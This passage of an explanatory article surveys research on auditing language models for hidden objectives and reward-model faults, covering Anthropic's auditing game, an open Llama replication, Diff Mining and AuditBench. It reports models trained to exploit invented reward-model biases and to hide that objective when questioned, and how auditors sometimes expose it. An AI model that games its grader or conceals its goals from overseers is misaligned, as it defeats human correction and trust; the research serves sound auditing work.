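Many different rewards can produce the same policy, so a similar policy doesn't prove that the rebuilt reward is the right one. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour. This limits what an auditor can learn about the original reward model's faults. For example, an auditor couldn't detect the leading Skywork model's bonus for triple spaces from a policy that never writes them.

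The rebuilt reward could even reverse one of the original model's preferences. Hahm and colleagues tested four published reward models, which penalised the word "AI" but still tended to select answers containing it. A network trained to recognise the selected answers would probably learn to score "AI" higher.

The method also needs some prior knowledge of the fault. Beigi and colleagues find the parts of a rebuilt reward that encourage hacking by comparing its sparse autoencoder features on ordinary answers with those on 100 to 500 answers already labelled as hacked. For length bias, this identified 22 features, which they grouped into verbosity, restatement, needless caveats and padding. An outsider who didn't already suspect a fault would have no labelled answers to compare. The outsider would also need the policy from before reinforcement learning, which isn't available for ChatGPT.

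### A game with 52 invented biases

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could work out a trained model's hidden objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught a version of Claude about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. They then trained it to exploit such biases and to hide that it was doing so when questioned.

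The model learned about the biases from synthetic documents. chrisg777 reports in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a set of reading notes on the study, that later training covered only 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, though the later training had never rewarded this, because it had learned from the documents what reward models supposedly favour and from the later training to do what they favour.

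The model also exploited new biases described in its prompt, and it exploited them more than comparable biases unrelated to reward models. This looks like reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, since the model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective:

| Team | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
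|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, only an API | No | No |

The training data seems to have mattered a lot. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary of the study, says sparse autoencoder features led auditors to the documents about reward model biases. In some cases a semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, would have found them too. Teams that found those documents could read about the biases in plain English. But every team with the data also had the weights, so we can't tell from the game how much each one helped.

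Automated auditors were less successful. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Success again depended mainly on interpretability tools and semantic search. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

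Auditors could also get the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had been trained to conceal things only in the assistant's replies, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". This happened in only 1.2% of samples, but an auditor who drew 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of seeing it at least once.

Marks thought it was "a little too early" to require audits of this kind, but that the industry should seriously consider making them best practice that year. The game suggests that outside auditors would achieve little if they had only API access.

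### The open replication

Anthropic's auditing game used a private model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, along with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

The researchers first trained Llama on the same synthetic documents, then used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and had a language model count how many of the relevant biases each one exploited. They used the two answers with the highest counts as the preferred answers and the two with the lowest as the rejected ones. Although they had removed all data involving five held-out biases, DPO made the model exploit those biases more often too. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers didn't have the same effect on the held-out biases.

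A final round of DPO taught the model to hide the objective. Before this round, when a user asked why it kept recommending documentaries, the model replied that reward models prefer answers that end with film recommendations, and cited a University of Oxford study that exists only in the synthetic documents. After the final round, it called the recommendations a way to explore a topic further. Automated questioning almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner knew the biases. Asking the model to write the user's next message no longer revealed it either.

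The model's internal activity was more informative. In a standard sparse autoencoder not trained on this model, one feature was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals or recommended a film. The same feature was active on the synthetic documents, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had linked the behaviours to what it read about reward models. However, in the original Llama the feature also responds to text about machine learning, so it might have been active on those documents anyway. The researchers are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

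### "Chocolate" and "Kotlin"

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found many of the replication's biases without asking the model anything. They ran the replication and the original Llama over the same ordinary web text. At each position, they computed this for every token v in the vocabulary:

Δ(v) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the original model

They listed the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then ranked tokens by how many lists they appeared in. With the recommended settings, the method lists 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. A token can rank highly even if it never becomes likely enough for the model to write it.

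Variants of "AI" took the top four places on the list, "Kotlin" came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. One of the invented biases was against nullable types, a feature of the Kotlin programming language. Names of chemical elements also ranked highly, matching a supposed preference for quoting atomic numbers. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Different texts exposed other biases. For example, Spanish and multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a held-out bias toward mentioning a colour in Spanish answers.

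Training the model to deny its objective in conversation evidently didn't remove these differences. But a word identifies a topic rather than a behaviour. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to test Kotlin code, but would still have to discover the aversion to nullable types. The researchers could match words to biases because they had the full list. They acknowledge that their evaluation was limited and call for more tests, such as auditing games.

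Diff Mining also needs the logits of both models, and both models must split text into the same tokens. It therefore suits open models with a public predecessor, but an outsider can't use it on a chatbot that returns only text.

### Would these methods work on an ordinary policy?

The models in these experiments were trained on descriptions of their biases. An ordinary policy gets only scores, so it may have no stored explanation for an auditor to find. The counselling policy, for example, learned to begin with "Okay" without any description of its reward model's bias towards the word.

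Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* how much such descriptions can help. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and all were then trained not to admit it. An investigating agent that could only chat with the models found the behaviour in about 40% of attempts on one group of document-trained models and about 34% on the matching group trained on conversations.

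The gap became much wider when the agent had a tool that generates many openings of raw text for the model to continue. The agent's success rate rose to 86.6% on the same document-trained models, but the gains on the conversation-trained models were modest and largely disappeared after stronger training in concealment. This is probably because a model trained on documents about itself can continue raw text by writing another such document. None of the 56 models learned its behaviour from a reward model's scores, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about ordinary policies, which are probably closer to the conversation-trained models.

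Diff Mining may also depend partly on the documents. In a model trained on false documents about cake baking and code comments, one group of boosted tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect. Diff Mining still did better than an earlier method when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the subject. It could plausibly find a verbal tic that came from scores alone, since a reward for "goblin" makes that token more likely. It seems less suited to finding flattery or excessive length, which no single token represents.

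The held-out biases show another problem with inferring a reward from a policy. The replication used colour words in Spanish answers although its training had never rewarded them. An outsider who inferred the reward from this habit would conclude that it favoured colour words, when the model had only been trained on text that described reward models as favouring them.

A fairer test would be to plant a quirk in a reward model, train a policy on its scores alone, and give auditors copies of the policy from before and after training. The policies that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained with planted biases would be a good starting point, but the auditors would not get the training answers and scores that the researchers' monitoring agent could read.

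A policy's habits can also come from pretraining or from the examples it learned to imitate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* argues that most sycophancy does. An outsider can check this only if the developer releases checkpoints from successive training stages, as Ai2 did with Tulu 3.

Even then, the comparison can lead outsiders to blame the wrong training stage, because developers reuse one model's answers to train the next. An outsider with checkpoints of GPT-5.5 might find the goblin habit already present before reinforcement learning and blame the fine-tuning examples, although an earlier model had probably learned the habit from its reward and its answers had carried the habit into those examples.
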